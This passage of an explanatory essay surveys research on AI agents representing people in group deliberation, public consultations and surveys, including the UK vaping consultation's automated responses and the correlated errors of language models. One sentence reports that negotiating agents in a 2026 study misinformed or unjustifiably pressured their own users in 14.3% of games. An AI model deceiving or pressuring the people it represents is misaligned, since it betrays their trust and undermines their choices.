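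High similarity alone doesn't show influence, since a group may agree with someone it has never heard from. In a second run of 6,000 discussions, which used only Google's Gemini models, similarity averaged 75.0 for a person's own group and 68.8 for other groups discussing the same topic. Having an agent in the discussion therefore raised similarity by about 6.2 points.

In the Gemini run, the agents' behaviour had effects that were small compared with 100 but large compared with 6.2. The first two figures below are based on the assumption that the effect grows steadily over the whole range.

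| Change in the agent | Gain in similarity |
|---|---|
| Writes about 100 words per message, not 5 | 3.4 points |
| Has a cooperativeness score of 1 out of 10, not 10 | 3.1 |
| States the person's preferred percentages | 2.5 |
| Asks for exaggerated percentages | 2.1 |
| Speaks last in each round, not first | 1.8 |
| Runs on the most influential Gemini model, not the least | 1.3 |

The same factors mattered in the main experiment, where the agents ran on models from five companies. Claude Opus 5 had more influence than each of the other models, and Mistral Large had less. Exaggerating was never better than stating the person's real percentages, and in the main experiment it was worse. Arguing from logic rather than from emotion and personal stories made no clear difference.

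Late speakers may have gained because they could answer everyone else just before the Policy Writer wrote its next draft. The Policy Writer also had instructions to make real changes in each draft, usually by shifting one priority by at least ten percentage points, which could have given the latest messages extra weight.

### Users with unequal agents

If two people care equally about privacy, but only one knows to tell their agent to write at length and refuse to compromise, that person will probably get a budget closer to what they want. The gain from long messages alone is more than half as large as the gain from having an agent in the discussion at all. If everyone gave the same instructions, the advantage would presumably disappear, but discussions would be longer and agents less willing to compromise.

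Anthis and colleagues point out that someone with detailed, firm views might reasonably want a more assertive agent. They suggest limiting how often each agent can speak. An organiser could also give everyone the same model, fix the length of messages and randomise the speaking order. Cooperativeness is harder to equalise, because an agent is supposed to represent its user's willingness to compromise. Averaging the budgets that people write themselves would remove the advantage of a pushy agent, but then nobody's arguments could change anyone else's mind.

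An organiser has less control when people bring their own agents. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings. For the same item, agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 sold for $2.68 more and bought for $2.45 less than agents running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, in a market where the median price was $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect, unlike in the Google DeepMind study, but an effect of a few percent could easily go undetected with only 69 people.

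People who have time to answer their agent's questions may do better than people who don't, so time may matter as well as money. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations between agents. Agents that could consult a simulated user throughout got payouts 13.7% higher on average than agents that had the user's preferences in their instructions but no user present. When the user gave real answers only at the start, the gain was 7.0%, and when the user said little more than "I'll leave it to you", there was no gain. A user's presence also had a drawback, since agents misinformed their own users or put unjustified pressure on them in 14.3% of games.

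*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) reports two proposed remedies, a basic agent service for everyone and rules that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. The rules could work for buying a bicycle, but in a public consultation they would separate people who need to decide together.

A better agent can also benefit people other than its user. In the bargaining game in *Choose Your Agent*, AI delegates proposed trades that were good for both sides, which raised the gains of players who weren't using a delegate by 21.6%. A group dividing a fixed budget has fewer opportunities for such trades.

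### What 746 people thought of it

Anthis and colleagues then recruited Americans online and registered their hypotheses in advance. After excluding those who failed an attention check, they had 746 participants. Each went through three processes in random order, on different topics:

- In *direct discussion*, the person joined four AI agents playing invented members of the public.
- In *pluralistic agents*, an agent interviewed the person and spoke for them in the discussion.
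- In *single AI*, the Policy Writer interviewed the person, read interviews with four invented people, and wrote the budget alone.

On a scale from 1 to 10, participants' average satisfaction was 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for pluralistic agents and 6.1 for single AI. The paper summarises the agents' performance as the share of a gap that they "recovered":

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{agents} - \text{single AI}}{\text{direct discussion} - \text{single AI}}$$

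It gives 68% for satisfaction, based on a questionnaire that people filled in after each process, and 82% for fairness, based on questions about matters such as bias and whether they had influenced the result. Neither figure comes from the scale of 1 to 10. The table shows how many standard deviations each process scored above single AI.

| Measure | Agents | Direct discussion | Share recovered |
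|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Satisfaction from 1 to 10 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Ratings during the discussion | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness | 0.25 | 0.30 | 83% |

The paper's headline figure for satisfaction is the highest of the three available. Its 82% for fairness presumably comes from unrounded figures. For fairness, the difference between agents and direct discussion was small enough to be due to chance.

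These percentages also depend on how people rated the single AI. If it had scored 5.1 out of 10 instead of 6.1, the agents' share on that scale would have risen from 53% (using the rounded averages) to 72%, even if the agents' own rating had stayed the same. The instructions may have made the single AI sound unappealing, since they stressed that it would work without further human input.

In direct discussion, too, participants talked with bots rather than other people, and one found the bots hard to keep up with. Participants were evenly split on whether they preferred having an agent or talking to other humans.

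Participants whose agents were less cooperative were more inclined than average to favour having an agent. One person complained that their agent "was steamrolled". If users like assertive agents and those agents also get more influence, companies that sell agents will have two reasons to make them assertive. About 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried about people manipulating the process.

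### Changing one's mind by proxy

Participants divided the budget themselves before and after each process. Their answers changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after an agent had spoken for them. The difference was statistically significant.

The difference between taking part oneself and leaving it to an agent could be larger than the study found. Participants with an agent were shown its discussion and rated the process after every round, so they read the arguments, whereas many Habermolt users may never look at their agent's discussion. Some of the change in both conditions is also likely to be test-retest noise, and the study had no condition in which people answered twice with nothing in between.

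A larger change isn't necessarily an improvement, since four AI agents could have talked someone into a worse view, but changing views is much of the purpose of deliberation. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual theory that balanced information and opposing arguments lead people to more considered judgments. If Ana's agent discusses Mill Street for her and another agent mentions that the bus will no longer stop outside her mother's flat, her agent may change its position. Ana still won't know about the bus, so she will hold her old opinion when she next talks to her neighbours.

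The Google DeepMind agents were allowed to update their positions when a person's reasons turned out to be wrong, as long as they didn't claim that the person had changed their mind. It is doubtful whether agents can update their positions as the person would. Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the records of respondents to a survey for a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll, in which citizens spent three days discussing whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among the real participants who took a side, support for resuming was 59.3% before the discussions and 59.2% after. The agents' discussions shifted support by up to 18 points, and with all six language models, a majority ended up against resuming.

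The agents also ended up with similar positions when they couldn't see each other's messages, so much of the change in their positions didn't come from hearing other views. The agents had only five facts about each person, and their discussions were far shorter than the real one. An agent that had interviewed its user might do better. It might also just stick to what the user said, since agents that restated their starting position rarely moved from it.

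Confidential discussions, one of the uses that Anthis and colleagues have in mind, would make this harder to check. If an agent changed its position because of a company secret, it couldn't tell its user why, and the user couldn't judge whether the same information would have persuaded them.

### Feeling well represented

Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately and hadn't said anything they wouldn't say. These self-reports are the study's only measures of accuracy for real people. Its appendices don't compare an agent's position with that of the person it spoke for.

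People's own ratings are weak evidence because people often don't notice when someone attributes the wrong view to them. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg secretly reversed two of people's answers to a survey about morality, and 69% missed at least one of the changes. Many then argued for the opposite of what they had said. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues did the same with political answers during a Swedish election campaign, and people detected at most 22% of the changes. In Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI responses and then had to justify their choice. When the experimenter showed them the response they had rejected instead of the one they had chosen, they failed to report the swap 91% of the time.

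In those experiments people believed they were seeing their own answers, whereas the participants here knew that an agent was speaking and may have been more alert. But the agents spoke for only three rounds, mostly in messages of 5 to 15 words, so there was little for anyone to object to.

People can also be satisfied with a bad result. In Project Deal, people rated individual deals 4.05 for fairness when Opus made them and 4.06 when Haiku did, on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what they got with Haiku.

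How accurate participants thought their agent was explained almost none of the difference in satisfaction between direct discussion and the process that used agents. Some of those who preferred direct discussion probably just wanted to speak for themselves.

A direct test would be fairly easy to add. After the interview, each agent could fill in the same budget as its user, and the researchers could measure how far apart the two budgets are. They would have to hide the user's survey answers from the agent, because the interviewing agent could see them in this study. They should also check whether the agent's budget is closer to the user's than the average participant's budget is.

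### One person among four simulated ones

Each group in the second experiment contained only one real person, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when agents for five real people disagree. The results on unequal influence come entirely from simulated people.

Gemini 3.6 Flash ran both the participants' agents and the Policy Writer. If the model is biased towards one priority, that bias could have shifted both the arguments and the final budget towards it, and participants might have mistaken this for agreement within the group.

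The task was simple, and Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that dividing money among four priorities makes it hard to detect changes in what groups decide. It also gives whoever writes the list of priorities a lot of power. On AI and the economy, the choices were growth, legal protection for human jobs, higher taxes on AI companies, and a basic income. Someone who wanted to spend the money on retraining workers could say so in the interview, but even a perfectly faithful agent could not have allocated any money to it.

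## Surveys and consultations that receive machine-written answers

Google DeepMind knew which messages in its experiment came from a machine because it had built the agents, but a city that puts a form on its website sees only the completed forms. Suppose software filled in three of the forms that support closing Mill Street to cars. The first is in the name of David Hill, a person somebody's program made up. Ana's assistant completed and sent the second without showing her. Tom's assistant drafted the third, but he read the answers, changed one and sent the form himself.

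The city should throw out David Hill's form because nobody holds the opinion on it, and counting it would give one side extra weight even if most residents agreed with that side. Throwing out Ana's form would leave a real resident out of the count. The answers on it are a guess at her view, but the city can ask her for the real ones. The city should treat Tom's form much like one he wrote with a friend's help, although people sometimes approve drafts too readily, as Fell's participants did with their energy agents.

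The essay *Who Answered This Survey?* makes a similar distinction between deception and delegation. A bot farm that runs hundreds of survey accounts is its example of deception. To illustrate delegation, it describes a store manager in Miami who comes home tired, starts a survey that pays $2.50 and tells his browser's AI agent to finish it. A fraud check might flag the manager and miss the bot farm. The essay attributes delegation mostly to low pay and tedious questions, and catching the manager would improve neither.

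The harm from a machine-written answer also depends on what the institution wanted. The survey company was paying for the manager's own opinion and didn't get it. A consultation collects arguments as well as opinions, and a comment pointing out that the closure would remove a bus stop is useful whoever wrote it. The greater risk is that machine-written comments will distort the count of people for and against the closure.

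### The vaping consultation

In late 2023 the UK government asked the public about its plans to phase out smoking and reduce vaping among children. The government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports that the form received 118,756 responses, of which the Department of Health and Social Care classed 90,835 as automated. The department analysed the other 27,921. Among those who answered the question on disposable vapes, 79.6% agreed that there should be restrictions, 18% disagreed and 2.4% didn't know.

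In a study published in the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026, Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore used a freedom-of-information request to examine the automated responses. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), a news report on the study, says that none of these responses contained written comments, all but two answered only three questions, and more than 99.9% opposed restrictions on disposable vapes.

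The table shows what the result would have been if the department had counted every response. It assumes that every genuine respondent answered the question and that every automated response opposed restrictions.

| Restrict disposable vapes? | Genuine | Automated | All responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 22,225 | 0 | 22,225 (18.7%) |
| Disagree | 5,026 | 90,835 | 95,861 (80.7%) |
| Don't know | 670 | 0 | 670 (0.6%) |

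The result shifts from more than four to one in favor of restrictions to more than four to one against them. Maani and Gilmore put the opposition at 81.3%. Their figure is higher, probably because about a thousand genuine respondents skipped the optional question.

Nobody outside the government can check whether the department classified the responses correctly. The department says the automated ones didn't follow the path people take when they fill in the form by hand, and that many were duplicates sent rapidly from a few internet addresses. It hasn't published its methods. It refused the researchers' first request because of the cost, refused a narrower one under exemptions for national security and law enforcement, and finally released only the content of the responses. Still, only large errors would change the outcome. Supporters outnumbered opponents by about 17,200 among the responses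 the department counted as genuine, so they would stay ahead unless real people had sent more than 19% of the responses it removed.

It is also unknown who sent them. Maani and Gilmore say the scale and uniform direction suggest a coordinated campaign, but the evidence doesn't identify a source or sponsor. The *Guardian* described the responses as AI, but the study doesn't specify what technology produced them. Language models may not have been involved, since a simple script can tick the same boxes 90,000 times.

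If the department's classification is right, the 90,835 responses were fabricated, not delegated to software by residents, so there was nobody whose views they could have represented accurately. In an earlier UK consultation on plain cigarette packaging, organised letter-writing campaigns produced 665,989 of 668,433 responses. Maani and Gilmore cite this as an example of mass submissions that the tobacco industry used to manipulate consultations, but unlike a fabricated response, a campaign response normally comes from a person who chose to sign a prepared text.

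Even with the automated responses removed, the rest came from people who chose to take part, so the 79.6% describes them and not the population as a whole. People aged 75 or over, for example, made up 2.4% of the individuals who responded and 8.7% of the population.

### How many survey takers use AI

The best evidence on real people comes from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly with records of 712,930 surveys and other tasks they had submitted. About 68% of the workers had used it to help with at least one submission, but they had made about 1,750 submissions each on average, and only 1% of all submissions were assisted. 21 workers accounted for 64% of the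 assisted submissions, and the rate of assistance didn't detectably rise between December 2022 and February 2026.

ChatGPT answered a subjective question, such as one about attitudes or preferences, in 55% of the assisted submissions, or about one in 180 of all submissions. The true rate could be higher, because three-quarters of the workers also regularly used other AI services that the researchers couldn't observe. It could be lower among people who rarely use ChatGPT. The researchers also couldn't confirm that workers copied ChatGPT's answers into their submissions.

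Surveys that ask people about their AI use give a wide range of figures, partly because they ask about different things. In *Hybrid Panels*, by Romberg, Gummer and colleagues (2026), 6% of 1,201 Prolific workers in Germany said they used AI to write or choose answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers about collecting data from people online, and nine of the 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey. The highest figure is from a 2025 study, where 34% of people on one platform said they had used language models for open-ended questions. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) cite that study in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*.

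Estimates of how often an agent completes the whole survey vary even more. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a 2026 study by Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, and colleagues. They flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk, another site that pays people for small tasks. Gordon suspects that old-fashioned scripts produced many of the flagged responses, because they were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure. Prolific paid for the study, and the political scientist Sean Westwood objects that outsiders can't examine the tool it used.

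*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that 6% to 41% of participants failed its tests for AI, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some who failed may have been people in a hurry. Detection is unreliable and its accuracy is disputed. Mercer (2026) found in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* that no single method solves the problem.

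The low figures from Prolific are a poor guide to what a city consultation would receive. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reply to Westwood* that platforms like Prolific track the same participants over time, so a fake one would need a credible history. (One of these researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it.) Most public consultations, by contrast, accept a form from anyone. Gordon, in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, argues that survey fraud pays too little to be worthwhile unless done on a large scale. That argument doesn't apply to someone who responds to a consultation to change a law rather than to earn a fee.

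### How the answers differ as a group

Wang and colleagues had AI agents fill in three real surveys while imitating particular people who had taken them. The agents answered more of the optional questions than the people did. In a survey on mental health in the technology industry, they typically answered ten, compared with two for people. Their answers were also more uniform in length, and the 2025 study that Wang and colleagues cite found that AI-written answers were more alike in general.

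Blank answers help a city see which questions residents don't care about. If most residents would skip a question about loading bays, but their agents all answer it with a sensible paragraph, the city will think that loading bays matter more to residents than they do. The paragraphs will also look as if conscientious residents wrote them. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* warns that careful, coherent answers, which researchers have long taken as a sign of good data, no longer show that a person thought about them.

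How far machine-written answers move a percentage depends on how many there are and how lopsided they are. If $s$ is their share of all answers, $m$ the percentage of them that say yes and $h$ the percentage of people who say yes, the published figure is

$$(1-s)\,h + s\,m$$

and the error is $s(m-h)$. At the 1% rate that Sehgal and colleagues found, the error can't exceed one percentage point. They cite another study's projection that AI help with 4.4% of responses would inflate a result by 2.3 points. For that to happen, the assisted answers would have to differ from people's own by about 52 points. In the vaping consultation, $s$ was 76% and almost every automated response gave the same answer.

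AI help with answers can also shrink the effects that experiments measure. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which AI help with 10% of responses reduced the measured effect of a treatment from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. We would expect this if the treatment had no effect on the assisted answers, since 90% of 0.40 is 0.36.

### Proof, disclosure and approval

To keep out David Hill, the city could ask for proof that each respondent exists. Survey companies already do this. According to *Solving the existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, by Verasight, members of Verasight's panel need a verified mobile number and details that match public records, such as voter registration or car ownership. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, says the company verifies participants' identities to the standard a bank would use. Ana and the Miami manager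 would pass any such check, because it shows that they exist, but not who chose their answers.

Proof of identity is hardest to provide for people with no phone contract, no car or no fixed address, whose views may be particularly important in a consultation about a street. Requiring it also discourages people from criticising a council that knows their name. The city could reduce this problem by posting a single-use code to each household member and storing the codes separately from the answers.

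Cheaper barriers also shut people out. Maani and Gilmore mention limiting the number of responses from each internet address and using puzzles meant to be hard for software. A limit could block residents of a care home who share one connection, and a visual puzzle can stop someone who is blind. Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos told the *Guardian* that every barrier to bots also makes it harder for real people to take part. Strict screening afterwards can also exclude real people's answers. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of software developers, screening removed about two-thirds of the responses that had come through one recruitment channel and passed earlier checks. The researchers accept that some of the removed responses may have been valid.

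Asking respondents whether an agent answered for them is easy, but it relies on their honesty and memory. Sehgal and colleagues asked a separate group of Prolific workers whether they had ever used AI to help with a study. About 11% said yes when asked directly, and an indirect method that hid individual answers gave an estimate of 14%. But 63% of that group used ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68% of those had used it on a study, as in the observed group, the figure should have been at least 43%. The two groups may have differed, and people may forget a single use from two years ago, so asking about the form they have just completed would probably work better.

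People also won't admit to using an agent if the city then ignores their answers. Banning agents seems to achieve little, at least on Prolific. Sehgal and colleagues could confirm that 60 assisted submissions there had broken an explicit ban, and researchers had approved and paid for all of them.

The city could also require Ana to approve the answers before her assistant sends them. Romberg and colleagues are planning a long-running German survey panel in which language models answer some questions and participants check a selection of the answers attributed to them. Of the people they asked, 83% said they would probably join an ordinary panel and 69% said they would probably join one of this kind. Those willing to join had more favourable views of AI, so the panel could overstate public enthusiasm for it.

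Approval also takes time, and people may barely read the draft. *Who Answered This Survey?* suggests asking people who would otherwise delegate for just two or three words on what matters most to them. If the city asked Ana for those words before showing her the draft, it could compare the draft with them. For example, if she answered "my mum's bus", an assistant's paragraph on traffic noise would look doubtful.

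### Reporting proxy answers separately

The vaping consultation also offers a model for labelling answers. Because of an international treaty on tobacco, the UK government required everyone to declare any links to the tobacco industry. It reported separately on the 307 respondents who declared links, and did not consider their views when deciding policy. The group was divided, with 64% of those who answered the question on disposable vapes supporting restrictions. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Responses to Public Consultations in the UK*, a Scottish consultation on disposable vapes in 2024 also required a declaration, and 19 of its 86 respondents reported links. But a label covers only what the form asks about, and the UK form didn't ask about links to the vaping industry.

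Suppose the city asked how each answer about Mill Street was produced and got these results:

| How the answer was produced | Yes | No | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident answered | 480 | 520 | 48% |
| Resident approved an agent's draft | 165 | 135 | 55% |
| Agent answered unseen | 525 | 175 | 75% |
| All | 1,170 | 830 | 58.5% |

The total shows a clear majority for the closure, while the residents who answered for themselves were narrowly against it. The agents may be biased, or their users may like the idea more than other residents do. The city could find out by asking a random sample of the 700 residents whose agents answered without showing them the answers. The agents were right overall if about 75% of the sample say yes, but not if only about half do. Without the labels, the city wouldn't know whom to ask. But the labels also make the result more complicated, and each side can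 quote it selectively.

Surveys have long labelled answers given by human proxies. The public data files of the Current Population Survey record whether each person's answers about work came from that person, a proxy or both, so researchers can compare the groups or leave the proxies out. An interviewer knows who is speaking, but with a web form the survey agency must rely on what the respondent declares. The label also doesn't show that the absent person agreed to the proxy, because the agency is the one that accepts it.

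In UK elections, a voter who can't get to the polling station can appoint a proxy to vote for them. One person can act as proxy for up to four voters, of whom generally no more than two can live in the UK. The ballot is secret, so officials can't check that the proxy followed the voter's wishes. In company votes, the UK's Companies Act requires a proxy to follow any instructions the shareholder gives. Under US securities rules, the proxy form must let shareholders vote for or against each proposal or abstain, and must state in bold type how the proxy will vote if they leave a choice blank.

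An agent could do the same for the city by marking each answer as one that Ana gave, one that she approved or one that it predicted. Labelling each answer would be more useful than labelling the whole form, because people often want help with only part of it. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 40% of the assisted submissions involved a single exchange with ChatGPT. The limit on how many voters one person can represent is harder to copy, because the same language model may be answering for thousands of residents.

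### People who need help to answer

A blind resident may have an assistant read the form aloud and tick the boxes they choose. Someone whose speech is affected by a stroke may use one to turn a few words into a paragraph. If the form includes the question "Did you use AI?", their answers will be counted with Ana's, even though they made every choice themselves. "Did you choose or approve each answer?" is a better question, and it doesn't require anyone to reveal a disability.

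Election law already distinguishes helping someone vote from voting in their place. The US Voting Rights Act lets voters who need help because they are blind, disabled or unable to read or write choose almost anyone to assist them, and their ballots count like any others. They can't choose their employer or a representative of their union, who might pressure them. A consultation on vaping could reasonably have a similar rule against using an assistant supplied by a vape company.

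Checks on whether a person filled in the form can go wrong in the same way. The health department described genuine respondents as people who had completed its form manually, a standard that some users of assistive software wouldn't meet. It also looked for mass duplication, which would have kept most of them from being wrongly flagged, but a city with only a few suspicious forms might not have that evidence. Paper forms, a telephone line and staff who can help would give people other ways to answer, though they would cost money.

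Some people can't approve a draft even with help, for example because of severe dementia. A consultation could follow FACIT's rule for patients and accept a proxy only in such cases. The form could then record that a proxy answered and whether the proxy was a relative, a care worker or an AI system.

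## How human and AI proxies compare, and how their errors add up

The city benefits from recording whether a relative or an AI system answered for someone only if it knows how far to trust each. The table gives a main result from each of the eight cases, next to the most useful baseline available.

| Who answers | What they know | Measure | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends and relatives, on immigration (Jäger) | Conversations, the person's general outlook | Exact match, three options | 57–63% | 69–74% for always giving the common answer |
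| Relatives, on treatment choices (Shalowitz and colleagues) | A shared life, sometimes a talk about treatment | Exact match | 68% overall, 78.4% where a baseline exists | 78.5% for a rule based on opinion polls |
| Relatives and carers, on quality of life (Sneeuw) | What they see from day to day | Correlation across patients | 0.56 | About 0 for ratings unrelated to the patient |
| Digital twins (Peng and colleagues) | About 500 of the person's answers | Distance-based accuracy; correlation across people | 0.748; 0.197 | 0.746; 0.145 with demographics only |
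| AI predictions of policy choices (Gudiño and colleagues) | Demographics, political orientation | Exact match, two options | 76.7% for the best model | 50% for random guesses |
| Habermolt's agents (Low and colleagues) | Notes from chats with the user | Similarity of opinions to one another | 0.745 | 0.649 after an interview on the topic |
| Google DeepMind's agents (Anthis and colleagues) | An interview with a simulated person | Overlap between the group's budget and the person's | 75.0 | 68.8 for groups without the person's agent |
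| Automated responses to the UK vaping consultation | Nothing, as no known person stands behind them | Support for restrictions if all responses count | 18.7% | 79.6% among genuine responses |

Three of the cases use exact matches, but the figures don't show that language models predict people's answers better than their friends do. Jäger's respondents chose among three answers and the Brazilian participants between two, and some questions have an answer that nearly everyone gives. It is fairer to compare each proxy with its own baseline. Friends did worse than their baseline, patients' relatives tied with theirs, and the Brazilian study doesn't report a comparable one.

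The correlation for relatives (0.56) is much higher than the one for digital twins (0.197), and both are of the same kind because they are calculated across people. But a relative can see whether a patient is able to walk, while the twins had to answer questions about subjects their records barely covered. The last three results in the table don't measure accuracy.

The Swiss study by Starke and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison of human and AI proxies. A trained model predicted people's resuscitation wishes better than their partners did, probably in large part because the model always gave an answer.

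### What relatives and models get wrong

Answers from relatives and models can often match a person's own while reflecting little about that person as an individual. In the stroke study by Bryant and colleagues, for example, overall agreement was 76.5%, lower than the 81% that would result from always giving the most common answer.

A proxy with little evidence about a person falls back on a default, which is often their own view for relatives and the model prior for a language model. Both kinds of proxy also have trouble with things they can't observe and with situations the person hasn't faced before. Relatives judge a person's walking more accurately than the person's mood, and surrogates in the stroke study did worst on an unfamiliar kind of clinical trial. Language models tended to assume that people wouldn't change their minds when the facts changed.

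Human and AI proxies differ mainly in how their defaults vary. Relatives each have their own views, so when they project those views onto the people they answer for, many of their errors point in opposite directions. But copies of one model all start from the same default, however many there are.

This is a difference of degree. Relatives share some biases too, such as rating patients' quality of life too low, and copies of a model will give different answers if their users' records differ enough. A shared bias is easier to fix in a model, because a developer who finds it can correct it for every user at once.

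### From individual errors to a total

Suppose a share $s$ of residents supports closing Mill Street to cars, and proxies report a share $a$ of supporters correctly and the same share of opponents. Reported support is then

$$r = s\,a + (1-s)(1-a)$$

where the second term counts opponents whom proxies report as supporters. If true support is 60% and proxies are right 68% of the time, like the patients' relatives, reported support is 0.6 × 0.68 + 0.4 × 0.32 = 53.6%. The closure still wins, but its lead shrinks from 20 points to 7.2. With equal error rates the lead is always multiplied by $2a - 1$, here 0.36, so proxies that are right more than half the time will shrink a lead without reversing it, apart from chance in a small group.

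The errors don't cancel, even though they are equally likely in both directions, because there are more supporters than opponents to misreport. Among 1,000 residents, the proxies misreport 192 supporters and 128 opponents. If they misreported 160 of each, they would still be right 68% of the time, but reported support would be exactly 60%. Projection can produce this balance, as it probably did in Jäger's survey.

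Now suppose that true support is 45%, and that AI assistants report 90% of supporters correctly but only 60% of opponents, because their default answer favours the closure. Reported support is 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4 = 62.5%. A proposal that most residents oppose appears to win easily, even though the assistants are right about 73.5% of residents, more than the proxies in the first example. A high accuracy figure is therefore not enough to judge whether the result is right unless the errors in each direction are reported separately.

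### Why more respondents don't help

Adding respondents reduces only the error that comes from chance. In the second example, chance would typically move the result by about 1.5 points with 1,000 residents and 0.15 points with 100,000. The shared error stays at 17.5 points in both cases, so the larger consultation would make the city more confident in a figure that is still wrong.

One can express a shared error $b$ as the number of randomly chosen people whose own answers would be equally accurate on average:

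$$n = \frac{s(1-s)}{b^2}$$

For the second example, this is 0.2475/0.0306, or about eight people, no matter how many assistants reply. For the first example, where the total is 6.4 points off, it is about 59 people. Peng and colleagues used the same reasoning to compare their twins with a survey of ten people.

Using assistants from several companies may not solve the problem, because different companies' models can make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined two public sets of multiple-choice results. In one set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

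Some of that agreement arises because certain wrong answers tempt everyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that raw agreement must be judged against how attractive each wrong answer is. Its measure of shared wrong answers ranged from 0.021 to 0.465 across four pairs of models, so some pairs share far fewer errors than others.

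Those tests had correct answers, which opinions don't. Kim and colleagues also asked 20 models to rate how well people's CVs fitted job descriptions, which is closer to a judgment. Measured against human ratings, the errors of models from different companies correlated at roughly 0.65. That figure is probably too high, because a careless human rating would make every model look wrong in the same direction.

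They then simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would have been rejected by all 20. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, the figure was about 20%. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates, but the result shows that using different models can still fail to give people a second chance. A resident with unusual views could likewise be misread in repeated consultations, whichever assistant they used.

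Checking one model's answers with another has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging less accurate models overrated them, because it marked their mistakes as correct when it made the same ones. Discussion between agents might not help either. Anthis and colleagues cite research in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the model prior as they debated, and other work in which groups of agents developed biases that none of them had alone.

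### Minorities and strong feelings

Proxies can get the average right and still understate disagreement. Suppose 90 residents rate the closure 5 out of 7 and ten rate it 1, for an average of 4.6. If the proxies halve everyone's distance from the average, the 90 come out at 4.8 and the ten at 2.8. The average is still 4.6 and the residents are still in the right order. But if the city counts ratings of 1 or 2 as strong objections, it will find none instead of ten.

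On a yes-or-no question, the minority can disappear completely, as in the shareholder example, where rounding each estimate turned 60% support into unanimity.

This also affects voting methods that let people show how much they care. One of the ballots Majumdar and colleagues studied gives each voter ten points to divide among local projects. A parent might put all ten on a playground, while a cautious agent might spread them over several projects that parents tend to like. The playground could then lose to projects that nobody feels strongly about.

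Researchers can make artificial answers match a population's without solving this problem for any individual. In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025) invented a varied set of agents and weighted them so that their combined answers matched real survey results. On questions held back from the fitting, this worked 41% better than simpler prompting. None of the agents stood for a real person, and the researchers note that different sets of agents can produce the same totals. The method may help estimate public opinion, but it doesn't produce an answer for Ana.

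### Representatives that lead to the same outcome

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) judge representatives by the decisions they lead to instead of by their individual answers. They argue that requiring a representative to copy a person's words is too strict, because much of the wording makes no difference to the result. Comparing words step by step can also be too lenient, since small differences may build up over a long discussion.

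Their measure compares a process involving the real participants with the same process after representatives have replaced some or all of them. In a simplified form, it is

$$D = \max_{m,\,v}\left|\,E[v(\omega_{\text{people}})] - E[v(\omega_{\text{reps}})]\,\right|$$

where $\omega$ is the outcome, $m$ is the decision procedure, $v$ is a way of valuing outcomes and $E$ is the average over chance. Taking the maximum means that the representatives have to do well even under whichever procedure and valuation in the chosen set show the largest gap. $D$ is zero when both versions of the process lead to equally good outcomes by every valuation.

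Suppose Ana would have written that she opposes the closure because her mother would lose her bus stop, but her agent writes that the closure would reduce accessibility. If the city only counts votes, the two answers have the same effect. If it summarises the comments and changes the plan in response, they may not, because the city would know to save the bus stop only if it had Ana's version.

The definition can miss errors in how individuals are represented. If agents swap Ana's vote with Tom's, an ordinary vote count gives the same result and $D$ is zero, although both people have been misrepresented. In a vote with thousands of participants, one wrong vote rarely changes the result, so almost any agent would look faithful. Including procedures in which Ana's answer alone decides the result would expose these errors.

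Jarrett and colleagues tested language models on records from 1,662 discussions of political questions among groups of three to five people in the UK. In each discussion, the participants each wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a joint statement, and the participants criticised the draft before the mediator revised it. The researchers trained models to write the criticisms and tested them on new people and new questions.

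Criticisms from untrained models significantly reduced people's agreement with the resulting statements, as estimated by a separate model. Criticisms from trained models reduced estimated agreement little or not at all, even when they replaced every criticism in a group.

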